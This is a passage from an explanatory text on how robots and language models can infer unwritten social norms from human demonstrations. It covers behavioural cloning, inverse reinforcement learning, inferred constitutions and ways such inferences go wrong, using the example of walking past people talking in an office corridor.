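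With cloning, the researcher doesn't have to choose β or guess what people are trying to achieve. But cloning learns the descriptive norm, so the policy also copies the violations, and the robot will walk between the talkers one time in ten.

Copying behaviour directly, known as behavioural cloning, can be enough if there are many demonstrations and the robot will work in the situations they cover. For example, a robot that has thousands of walks to copy and only has to get past people in the corridor where the camera hung may need nothing more. But if somebody moves a table and the detour grows from 2 metres to 6, the policy has no w to weigh against the extra distance. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) observes that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

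### How small mistakes add up

One reason is that good demonstrators rarely show how to recover from a mistake. Suppose a cloned robot takes a wrong step one time in a thousand where the demonstrators went, but a wrong step takes it somewhere they never went, and every step after that is wrong too. It would average 4.9 wrong steps in a walk of 100 steps and 18.8 in a walk of 200. A robot that recovered at once would average 0.1 and 0.2.

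This is called compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a learner errs with probability ε in the situations demonstrators reach, and the penalty for each step is at most 1, the learner's total penalty over T steps exceeds the demonstrators' by at most T²ε. For the two walks, this limit is 10 and 40, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the extra penalty.

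More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a model to copy a person steering a kart round a floating track in a video game. The model kept falling off no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. In a second game, the trained model got stuck against obstacles, because the demonstrator (a planning program) always jumped well before reaching them.

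Their remedy, DAgger, collects answers for the situations the learner gets itself into.

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what she would do in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

With one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. The limit becomes uTε, where u is the most damage one wrong action can do if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If she can quickly correct the mistake, u is small and the damage grows only in proportion to the length of the task, but otherwise u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, questioning the demonstrator is no better than cloning. The corridor is a fairly favourable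 case, since a robot that has drifted towards two talkers can usually back away.

For tacit norms, though, the problem with step 3 is that it asks people what they would do instead of having them show it. A woman might look at a picture of the robot half a metre from her colleagues and describe her next move, but people often act differently from how they answer on paper. It seems better to have her take the controls, or walk on from the robot's position herself, with her colleagues still there to react.

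Compounding error may also be less of a problem than the T² limit suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with the logarithmic loss above, the shortfall need only grow in proportion to T. The proof assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, that it uses one policy throughout the task, and that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Office walkers don't always do the same thing, and when behaviour varies, the T² growth can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make cloning worse.

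*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines how many actions a robot should carry out before it looks at its surroundings again. Compounding errors significantly affected the answer only with the smallest data set, 100 demonstrations. So it is reasonable to start with cloning, include some walks that begin from awkward positions, and turn to DAgger if the robot still gets lost.

Adversarial imitation instead trains a second network to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrators', and rewards the learner for being hard to distinguish from them. The learner has to match how often demonstrators reach each situation as well as what they do there, so drifting off course lowers its reward. Ho and Ermon show that this amounts to inferring a reward function with IRL and then planning with it, without writing the function down. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023),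 the error of such methods grows only in proportion to task length if demonstrations are unlimited.

The learner has to practise, however. A robot would interrupt many conversations before it learned not to, so it needs to practise with simulated people who react as real ones do. This training still doesn't produce a w that anyone can read.

### What a language model already knows

Unlike the learners above, which learn about conversations only from the recordings, a language model has already been trained on text about millions of them. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 places, giving 555 cases such as laughing at a job interview. In the United States, 555 people each rated 50 cases from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the researchers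 asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.68 points on average, and every participant's own ratings were further from the average than that. Three later models were each closer to the average than at least 98% of participants.

The comparison slightly favoured the models, because they were predicting the average while the people were giving their own opinions. It still shows that a great deal about unwritten norms can be learned from text. But the cases were coarse, and text probably contains much less about finer details, such as how far apart two people talking must stand before someone can walk between them.

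When one model rated a case too high or too low, the others also tended to err in the same direction (correlations of 0.29 to 0.60), so a second model is a weak check on the first. For example, people rated reading in church 6.4, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7, and two of the other three models were also too low. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people were thinking of hymns and prayers, while the models' predictions were based on somebody reading alone during the service.

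### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

Fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations is behaviour cloning with text. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. Each word becomes part of the next situation, so errors could compound here too. However, Foster and colleagues found in simplified tests that sequence length made little difference.

These methods are new in starting from a pretrained language model. Shaikh and colleagues' DITTO could work from four emails because the model could already write emails. For the same reason, a fine-tuned model will probably rely on its earlier training in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

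*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how persistent that can be. It applies the idea behind IRL to the models themselves. In the test, somebody has baked a cake and asks how it was. The model is given the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". The researchers use the formula from maximum-entropy IRL, with a reward that is a weighted sum of being informative, being kind and coming across as the speaker wants to.

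Researchers trained two existing chat models on two sets of feedback with two methods, in all eight combinations, and tracked the weights throughout. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback or the method did. If this holds for other norms, a model fine-tuned on the conversations of tactful nurses could keep much of its original balance between honesty and kindness.

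Earlier researchers had fitted the same formula to people. One could therefore fit it to both the demonstrators and the fine-tuned model and see whether the weights agree. This would check only the trade-offs that someone thought to include in the formula.

### Writing out the norm

A language model can also be used to state the norm in words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does this for choices between two texts. It uses people's choices to infer a constitution, which is a list of written principles like those developers use to train a model.

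1. Show a language model a pair of texts and the one a person preferred, and ask for principles that would explain the choice. Repeat for many pairs.
2. Group similar principles and keep one from each group.
3. For each principle, have the model say which text in each pair it favours, or that it does not apply.
4. Discard principles that rarely apply or don't help predict the choices, and keep the few with the best record.
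5. Give the list to a model and test whether it can predict choices that played no part in writing it.

A researcher can apply the method to demonstrations by pairing what a person did with something that person could have done instead, as DITTO does with emails.

The attraction is that people can read the inferred principles and correct them. In two large collections of people's choices between chatbot answers, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of the pairs and matched people's choices in about 57% of those. Few people would say they want long-winded answers. Someone who sees that principle on the list can remove it before a model learns from it, which is much harder with a cloned policy. Findeis and colleagues caution that a principle may fit the choices without having guided them. Longer answers, for example, may have contained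 more of what people wanted.

A demonstrator's approval of a principle proposed by the model is weaker evidence than a correction. In their dumbfounding studies, McHugh and colleagues found that people will endorse a reason that had nothing to do with their judgment, so demonstrators may approve a plausible principle that the model made up.

The lists also predict choices only moderately well. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested the method on three datasets of choices with six sets of models. A model with the list in its prompt correctly predicted 64.5% of unseen choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

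More worryingly, the list of principles did not determine which text to choose. The researchers compared that model's decisions with a simple majority vote, in which each principle counts once for the text it favours. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time, although they used the same principles. Different models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both classified a principle as applicable, they chose the same text about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when the same model was asked twice.

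A list of principles doesn't specify which one takes priority when they conflict. The model applying the list has to decide, and Clifford and colleagues point out that it can do so from its own background preferences. Some of the 64.5% may therefore reflect those preferences.

Better principles narrow the gap between majority voting and giving the model the full list. Clifford and colleagues tested each candidate principle on a small sample, dropped the weak ones, and had the model rewrite middling ones after seeing where they had succeeded and failed. Majority voting then predicted 64.6% of unseen choices, up from 60.7%, while the model with the full list predicted 65.5%. So having the model judge one principle at a time, then combining its judgments by a rule that anyone can inspect, loses little accuracy. For the corridor, the researcher could also treat each principle as a feature and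 use IRL to find its weight from the recordings. The model would then supply features that nobody had thought of.

### Models that expect too much punishment

The model's own assumptions can lean one way, which makes them matter more than if they were random. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested what models expect to happen after someone breaks a norm. Their data set, NormReact, has 450 everyday violations from Reddit, such as wearing a friend's underwear. They asked 871 people in the United States what onlookers would feel, would do and should do, and varied whether the onlooker was close to the offender, an acquaintance or a stranger. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

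People expected a good deal of restraint, especially from strangers.

| Expected response | Family and close friends | Acquaintances | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| Confront the offender | 35% | 12.5% | 8% |

The models predicted sanctions in many cases where people expected none, and matched people's answers less well for more distant onlookers. They also predicted far too much gossip. When the question changed from what onlookers would do to what they should do, the models' answers shifted towards telling the offender off, while people preferred restraint in both cases. The models also largely failed to predict the shame or guilt that relatives may feel on the offender's behalf.

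The bias varied between models. The three commercial models and one open model did shift towards inaction for strangers. Rai and colleagues suggest the bias may arise because training text contains more outrage than everyday tolerance, or because later training rewards decisive answers, but they did not test either explanation. They also used only one wording of the questions, and compared the models with what people expect, which may be harsher than what really happens.

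Language models can predict very well how inappropriate an act is and still misjudge how people will respond to it. A model that overestimates punishment could miss norms whose violations people tolerate without objecting. Suppose somebody walks between two people who are talking, and neither objects. Suppose also that a norm against this was as likely as not beforehand, and that the talkers would object 5% of the time without a norm and 40% of the time with one. Their silence then lowers the probability of a norm from 50% to 39%. A model that expects objections 90% of the time when there is a norm would instead lower it to about 10%.

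### Inferring with and without the demonstrations

A researcher can find out how much of a written norm comes from the model by running the inference twice.

1. Have the model write principles for walking past people in an office corridor without showing it any recordings.
2. Have it do so again with the recordings, asking for the same number of principles in the same format.
3. Let the same model use each list to predict the same unseen cases.
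4. Look at the cases where the two predictions differ.

Suppose the lists give the same answer in 80 of 100 cases, and the list based on recordings is right in 15 of the other 20. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so the model probably learned something from the recordings. If that list is right in only 10 of the 20, there is no sign that the model learned from them, however accurate both lists are overall. The newer models in the tutoring study by Cho and colleagues did not clearly pass a comparison like this.

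When the lists do equally well, the model may have already known the norm, or it may have ignored the recordings. Findeis and colleagues faced this problem with a set of ordinary preferences. GPT-4o already shared most of them, so adding principles could hardly improve its predictions. They therefore reversed every choice, so that the worse answer counted as preferred, and inferred the principles again from 65 pairs. On 65 unseen pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without the principles and 66% with them. Its own preferences favoured the opposite choices, so the improvement must have come from the data. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same principles, did no better than chance. The researcher should therefore run this check on both the model that writes the norm and the model that will apply it.

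Reversed recordings would also work for the corridor. If the model still writes "do not walk between people who are talking" after seeing nine people in ten walk between them, the rule comes from its own assumption. It is even better to test the model on real cases where local custom differs from what an outsider would guess, such as the dormitory where students walked between talkers more freely.

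Principles on both lists may well be correct, but the model would have written them anyway. The researcher should mark them as the model's assumptions and ask the people in the office about them first.

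## How demonstrations mislead, and how to tell

A norm inferred from recordings can be wrong even when none of it comes from a language model's own assumptions. Several of the mistakes below fit the recordings perfectly, so fit is a poor guide to whether the norm is right. Signs of a mistake usually appear elsewhere, such as in a second corridor or in how people react when they watch the recordings.

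### Many explanations fit the same behaviour

IRL normally assumes that people more or less try to get what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner could infer without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

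Behaviour alone cannot settle this, because for any behaviour and any reward function there is some planner that connects them. Here are four explanations of why people go round the talkers:

- They want to avoid interrupting, and they choose sensibly.
- They want to interrupt, and they always do the opposite of what they want.
- They want nothing, and this is simply how they walk.
- They want to make exactly the movements they make, for their own sake.

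All four predict the same walks, but a robot that acted on the second would go looking for conversations to drive through.

Recordings from more corridors would not rule out the second explanation. In maximum-entropy IRL, the probability of a path depends on β multiplied by its reward. Reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, so each path has the same probability under the first explanation as under the second, whatever the building. The better-known ambiguity in IRL is milder. Even when the learner has the right model of how people choose, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work showing that recordings from several environments can reduce this ambiguity. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement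 Learning*, economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from people's choices.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program for "they want nothing, and this is how they walk" only has to describe the walking. Every other explanation has to reproduce the walking too, so none can be much shorter. The reversed explanation needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. Both results hold for any programming language that can express such small changes briefly.

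Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones. A full account of a person has to specify how strong each of her biases is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, so an account of someone's mistakes contains judgments that her behaviour does not determine.

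One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think Bob's hand is weaker because he is unlikely to hold both tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his hand is stronger because he seems confident. Either combination of goal and belief explains the call, even though the goals are opposites.

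*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two physical theories are interchangeable in practice if they always make the same predictions. But a robot has to act on the preferences it infers, so it matters which goal it attributes to Alice.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and ordinary IRL already contains several. Assuming a positive β rules out people who always do the opposite of what they want. Using only length and crossing as features rules out people who value each movement for its own sake, because those features cannot describe that reward. If we assume that people without goals would ignore distance, then seeing fewer people go round when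 the detour grows from 2 metres to 4 is evidence that people do have goals.

Another reply is that researchers can also use people's apologies, complaints and statements of what they want. This evidence helps only if one assumes something about people in general, for example that they mostly apologise for things they regret. Apologies are behaviour too, so a determined defender of the reversed explanation could claim that people apologise when they are pleased with what they did. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that people may report their preferences dishonestly or be swayed by the wording of a question. Still, hardly anyone would dispute that people mostly apologise for things they regret, so that assumption is much easier to defend than one about how people weigh metres against interruptions.

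The result is a reason for researchers to write down their assumptions. No pattern in the recordings will reveal this problem, but researchers can change one assumption at a time and see whether the inferred norm changes. If it does, and no recording could test that assumption, they need another kind of evidence for it.

### The model of human choice is wrong

A learner's model of how people choose can be roughly right but wrong in its details. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how much these errors can distort the inferred reward function. It measures the distance between the inferred and true reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

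A wrong β is harmless in their analysis, as they had already shown in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Behaviour depends only on β times the reward, so a learner that assumes half the true β will infer rewards twice as large, and the ranking of policies stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point.

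Halving β raised w from 4.2 to 6.4 in the corridor example because that calculation fixed the penalty per metre at 1 point, so only w could adjust. Suppose the learner can choose both weights and has recordings of both the 2-metre and the 4-metre detour. If it assumes that β is 0.5, it infers a penalty of 1.79 points per metre and 7.98 points per interruption. The ratio is 4.45 metres per interruption, the same as before. A wrong β is therefore harmless only if the recordings include detours of different lengths and the learner is free to rescale every weight.

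Mistakes about how people value the future are more dangerous. IRL usually assumes that people discount future rewards, multiplying a reward by a fixed number, such as 0.9, for each step they wait for it. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's number is even slightly wrong, its error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

In a version of their example, a walker can go straight to the door or stop at a noticeboard first. One reward function gives the noticeboard no value. Another gives her 900 points for reaching it and takes away 1,000 when she leaves one step later. If her discount factor is 0.9, the later loss counts as 900 and cancels the gain, so both functions predict the same behaviour. A learner that assumes 0.9 therefore cannot distinguish them. But if her discount factor is really 0.89, the loss counts as 890, and the second function gives her a net 10 points for stopping. Multiplying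 the rewards by a thousand would make this false incentive a thousand times larger.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about what an action leads to. Two reward functions can be equivalent on a slippery floor, where a step to the right may drift diagonally, even though on a dry floor one favours going right and the other going left. In the corridor, the learner could easily be wrong about what a walker expected. Someone who cuts between two people because she thinks they are saying goodbye may still care a lot about not interrupting.

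These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to produce them. A reward function that gives 900 points for reaching a noticeboard and subtracts 1,000 for leaving is bizarre, and a learner limited to length and crossing could not express it. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions may help, as long as the true one remains among them. A neural network that learns its own features has much less of this protection.

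More encouragingly, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports that if a demonstrator behaves as though she had a slightly different reward function, the learned reward works about as well in new places as she would herself. But this assumes her mistakes take that form, which is hard to check.

People also look only a limited distance ahead, and how far depends on the situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds this into IRL. Its method learns one reward function and several policies, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps and estimates the rest. A separate component weights the policies according to the current situation. The method was tested on 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a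 simulated highway. On episodes kept out of training, it correctly predicted 64.7% of actions for crossing and 71.8% for overtaking, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method.

The reward function it inferred was consistent with the standard method's, so the better predictions seem to come mainly from the model of planning. This fits Milli and Dragan's finding that a better model of behaviour need not lead to better inferences about what people want. Simple models can also be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that applied IRL to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But recommending a good route tolerates more error than working out why people chose it.

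In the corridor, people's limited foresight would produce a pattern in the learner's errors. If people who come round a corner and suddenly meet the talkers cut between them more often than people who saw them from far away, the learner should not assume that both groups had the same chance to plan. Researchers can record when the talkers came into view, fit several models of choice, and place the most trust in conclusions that hold under all of them. The models may still share a mistake, such as assuming that people have stopped learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes this assumption even in earlier methods that allow for people's errors.

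### People break norms they hold, or follow norms they reject

Even with a perfect model of how people choose, a learner can recover only what their behaviour expresses. If most people cut between their colleagues while believing they shouldn't, the learner learns the descriptive norm but misses the injunctive one.

The opposite can also happen, when people conform to a norm they privately reject. *Why Do Opinions and Actions Diverge?* (Song, Cvetkovic and Su, 2025) reviews classic work on this. The economist Timur Kuran described how social pressure leads people to hide their preferences in public. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people often repeated a unanimous group's answer even when it was plainly wrong. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller studied students' attitudes to drinking on campus and found pluralistic ignorance, in which people behave alike in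 public but believe their private attitudes differ from everyone else's.

Song and colleagues simulate this with a simple rule. Each person has a private opinion between 0 and 1 and chooses an action as close as possible both to that opinion and to the group's average action. The result is

action = φ × (own opinion) + (1 − φ) × (average action)

where φ is how committed the person is to her own opinion. Suppose 0 means not drinking at all and 1 means drinking heavily. A student with an opinion of 0.2, in a group whose average is 0.8, will drink at a level of 0.62 if φ is 0.3. A learner that saw only her drinking would think she rather approved of it.

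The formula also implies that people's actions differ less than their opinions. If opinions stay fixed and everyone keeps adjusting, the average action settles at the average opinion, but each person's action differs from that average by only φ times as much as her opinion does. With φ at 0.3, recordings would show less than a third of the real disagreement. In the full simulation, where opinions also shift towards the actions people see, a small group that never compromises can sometimes get everyone else to enforce an unpopular norm. The simulation shows how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does in practice.

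People often show discomfort when they violate a norm. Those who cut through may duck, hurry or apologise, and they may object when somebody else does the same. False conformity is harder to see because the behaviour shows no obvious discomfort. People may reveal it by acting differently when they think nobody is watching, or by giving private answers that differ from what they believe others would answer.

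Researchers can therefore privately show people films of the behaviour and ask separately whether they would do it themselves, whether it bothers them, and whether they think it bothers others. Private answers can still be polite or flattering, and a film may annoy people less than a real interruption would.

If the answers show that nobody minds but everyone thinks others do, it is unclear what the robot should do. There could still be a social norm on Bicchieri's account, even though the beliefs behind it are false. A robot that drove between the talkers would do something each of them privately accepts, but onlookers might be embarrassed on the talkers' behalf. More recordings will not settle this, and the people in the office would have to decide, preferably after seeing the results.

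### The occasion for the norm never arises

If nobody in the recorded conversations is crying, the learner has no evidence about how much more room to leave someone who is. In maximum-entropy IRL, the observed and expected counts of passing a crying person are both zero, so the weight on that feature stays at its initial value. That value is usually zero, so the robot ignores whether someone is crying.

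This failure is fairly easy to detect. In Bayesian IRL, the recordings leave the probabilities for that weight unchanged. With a neural network, the researcher can train several copies from different random starting points and see whether they disagree about the missing situation. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the copies may all extrapolate in the same way.

Economists often have no data on how people behave in the situation they want to study, so they fill the gap with assumptions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little to show how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues instead inferred car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to predict what people would do under other rates. This can work when the new situation changes something the preferences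 already cover, such as a price, but knowing how far people will walk to avoid an ordinary interruption may reveal very little about what they would do around someone who is grieving.

The most direct remedy is to stage the missing situation or ask people to compare videos of it. These methods have the weaknesses of staged and stated choices, but a rough estimate is better than an estimate of zero that arises only because the situation never came up. If neither method is possible, the robot should probably keep well away or ask for help.

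A person's surroundings may also hold evidence of what people did on earlier occasions. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah and colleagues observe that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a robot enters a busy room and finds a fragile vase unbroken, people have probably been taking care not to knock it over. Shah and colleagues call their method for inferring preferences from such evidence Reward Learning by Simulating the Past.

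1. Take a candidate reward function.
2. Work out what people with that reward function might have done before the robot arrived, using a maximum-entropy model of how they choose.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have left the room as it is now.
4. Favour the reward functions for which this total is high.

In small simulated environments, the method learned to avoid unwanted side effects and learned about some things that people would want the robot to do.

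The carpet example in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates this reasoning. A robot can reach its goal along a paved path or across a carpet, and the carpet is clean. Suppose that people who don't mind walking on the carpet do so half the time, people who follow a norm against it avoid it 95% of the time, and every crossing leaves a mark. After ten people have passed, the chance that the carpet is still clean is 60% if they follow the norm and 0.1% if they don't mind walking on it. A robot that initially assigned the norm a probability of 10% should now assign it about 99%. If only one person has passed, it should assign 17%.

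The robot therefore needs a good idea of how long people have been in the room. The method also assumes that they chose fairly sensibly, that the robot can predict how their actions would change the room, and that carelessness would have left a trace. The last assumption fails for interruptions, since walking between two people leaves no trace. The method is better suited to norms about objects, such as not tidying a colleague's desk. It lets the robot learn from what people did before the camera arrived, but not about situations that never came up in that time.

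### The learner latches on to the wrong cue

Sometimes the demonstrations include the right occasions for a behaviour, but something else is always present too. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called one version of this problem causal confusion in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A behaviour-cloning model that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recordings very well. When the model drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so nothing makes it start braking. A model trained with the dashboard covered drives better, even though it has less information.

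A robot in the corridor could make the same mistake with its own direction of travel. Someone who has begun to steer towards the wall nearly always continues, so the robot can predict most steps by repeating the previous one. It may then never learn what makes people start to turn, and it may drive straight at the people talking.

A learner can make a related mistake when inferring a reward function. Suppose everyone who stops to talk does so beside the coffee machine. The recordings then determine only the combined penalty for passing between talkers and passing close to the machine, say 4.45 metres. If the learner attributes the whole penalty to the machine, its predictions for that corridor will still be perfect, but elsewhere the robot will avoid unattended coffee machines and drive between people who are talking.

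A learner that predicts recordings much better than it acts may be relying on a misleading cue. A stronger sign is that it performs worse when given more information. De Haan and colleagues train a policy that can work with different subsets of the inputs, then find the right subset by letting it act a few times or by asking the demonstrator about selected situations. Researchers can also separate the cues directly by asking two people to talk somewhere else or filming the machine with nobody beside it.

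The main limit of hiding inputs is that somebody first has to suspect that a cue is misleading. The number of possible subsets of inputs also doubles with each added input, so a robot with 20 inputs has about a million to choose from. Hiding an input can also remove information the robot needs, such as a walker's current direction, which affects which routes are easy for her.

### The demonstrator saw something the learner did not

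The reverse problem arises when the recording lacks the information that guided people. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B for the rest, but the data set does not include blood pressure. Standard IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors chose wrongly a quarter of the time, although every decision was correct.

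Some of the randomness in people's behaviour may therefore exist only for the observer. Rawat and Rust explain that economists often assume in their models that each person makes the best choice given everything she knows, and that her choices look random because the researcher sees only part of it. On this view, β partly depends on how much the observer has missed.

Suppose people walk between the talkers only when one of them waves them through. This happens one time in ten, and the camera does not pick up the wave. The learner observes 90% of people going round and, with β = 1, estimates w at 4.2 metres. Because the true norm depends on the invitation rather than the length of the detour, a robot using that estimate would drive uninvited through any conversation that required a detour longer than 4.2 metres, and would ignore an invitation when the detour was shorter.

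Benac and colleagues estimate how much information might be missing from the recorded data. They first find the reward function that best explains the data and hold it fixed. Then, for each episode separately, they look for the smallest adjustments to the reward that would make the recorded actions appear close to the best available. Large adjustments suggest that something important went unrecorded, and their locations suggest where to look. In tests that included simulated navigation and cancer treatment as well as intensive-care records, the adjustments grew with the amount of missing information and were mostly unaffected by the loss of unimportant details.

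The method does not identify what is missing, and it assumes that the demonstrators are experts who act almost optimally. That assumption may be reasonable for doctors choosing a treatment. It is riskier for norms, because the method would attribute all rude behavior to information that the demonstrator had but the camera did not record.

When people act differently in situations that look identical on film, the film may be missing a cue. A simple remedy is to ask walkers straight afterwards why they took that route. Someone who cannot state the norm can often still say "she waved me through". The researcher can then record sound, faces and gestures, and check whether the behaviour looks less random. Asking only works if people noticed the cue, and they may miss a slight glance or a change in posture.

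### Inability or habit looks like a norm

A porter whose trolley is too wide to fit between people who are talking has to go round them. If the learner wrongly believes that he could have gone between them, it treats his detour as strong evidence of a norm, and after watching a dozen such porters it could be almost certain that the norm exists. Skalse and Abate cite research showing that mistakes about which options people had can sometimes be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

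Habit is harder to tell apart from a norm, because the person could have done otherwise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that reward functions learned from people reflect their whole state of mind at the time, including biases, beliefs and passing urges as well as preferences. If someone always walks along the wall without thinking, the learner will infer that they value staying close to it.

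Both kinds of false norm persist when their supposed reason disappears. The porter avoids the same gap when it lies between two plants, and the creature of habit walks along the wall even in an empty corridor. Neither changes route much when the detour is longer. Widening the gap, or recording the porter without his trolley, would show whether he avoids the gap because he can't get through it. To test for habit, the researcher can observe the same person in a different building, or ask the talkers to stand by the wall, where the usual route would interrupt them.

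Discarding habits altogether can still be a mistake. Franklin and colleagues describe preference and behaviour as influencing each other, so people may come to like what they are used to doing. They also note that people tend to prefer activities they find easy. If everyone in an office has kept to the left for years, a robot that keeps to the right may now annoy them, in which case the habit has become a norm. Their reactions to the robot are better evidence of such a norm than the routes they walk.

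| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Several explanations fit | The norm changes with an assumption that no recording can test | State the assumption and support it with other evidence, such as apologies |
| Wrong model of choice | Errors follow a pattern, such as more cutting through after a blind corner | Fit several models and vary the detour |
| Norm broken | Apologies, hurrying, or objecting when others do it | Have people judge films of the behaviour |
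| False conformity | Behaviour changes when nobody is watching | Ask privately what people think and what they believe others think |
| Missing occasion | The estimate is the same before and after the recordings | Stage it, compare films, or examine how people have left the place |
| Misleading cue | Good predictions but poor behaviour | Separate the cues and let the robot act in a safe test |
| Unrecorded information | Different actions in situations that look the same | Ask walkers why, then record more |
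| Inability or habit | The behaviour continues when the reason for the norm is gone | Change what people can do, or record them elsewhere |

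## Checking the inferred norm

The usual way to check a learned norm is to infer it from some of the recorded walks and test how well it predicts the others. This catches a norm that fits only the walks used to infer it. But the held-out walks come from the same corridor, so the test cannot detect a robot that has learned to avoid the coffee machine when it should have learned not to interrupt.

Watching the robot act on what it has learned can mislead in the same way. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a robot that has learned the order A, C, B. As long as A is available, the robot does what she wants. If A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, which she likes least. Observers can also make the opposite error, because a robot with the right reward function will still behave badly if its planner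 is poor.

### Changing one factor at a time

The paired films that test whether people can state a norm can also test a norm that a machine has inferred. The researcher has people judge each film, works out what the norm implies for the same film, and compares how much the two results change between the films in a pair. If the share of viewers who object rises from 10% to 70% when the two people are talking, the norm's penalty for driving between them should rise too. The penalty should stay the same if moving the coffee machine doesn't change viewers' judgments.

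Pairs in which nothing relevant changes are easy to leave out, but they expose a learner that has picked up whatever happened to be common. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in a simulated world of cafés and shops, where a newcomer has to work out a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red cross that everybody can see. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had followed eight of the norms perfectly, so the researchers retested it on those eight after giving all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still scored 100% on six of the eight.

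Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result in *EgoGapBench*. They took questions about what someone wearing a camera should do next and added an option describing what another person in the scene was doing. The right answer didn't change, but the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell by nearly half. A model that tends to copy whoever is in view can appear to have learned the norm if the test doesn't include that option.

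People disagree, so no norm will match every shift. The researcher can split the viewers into two groups, see how well one group's judgments predict the other's, and treat that as roughly the best score a norm could get.

### Situations where the explanations disagree

A few unusual situations can distinguish between the three rules that fit the ordinary walks around the talkers. The table shows what each rule predicts when the shortest route runs straight between two people.

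| New situation | "Do not cross between people who are talking" | "Stay a metre away from everybody" | "Walk along the wall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two silent strangers, 1.5 metres apart | Between | Round | Round |
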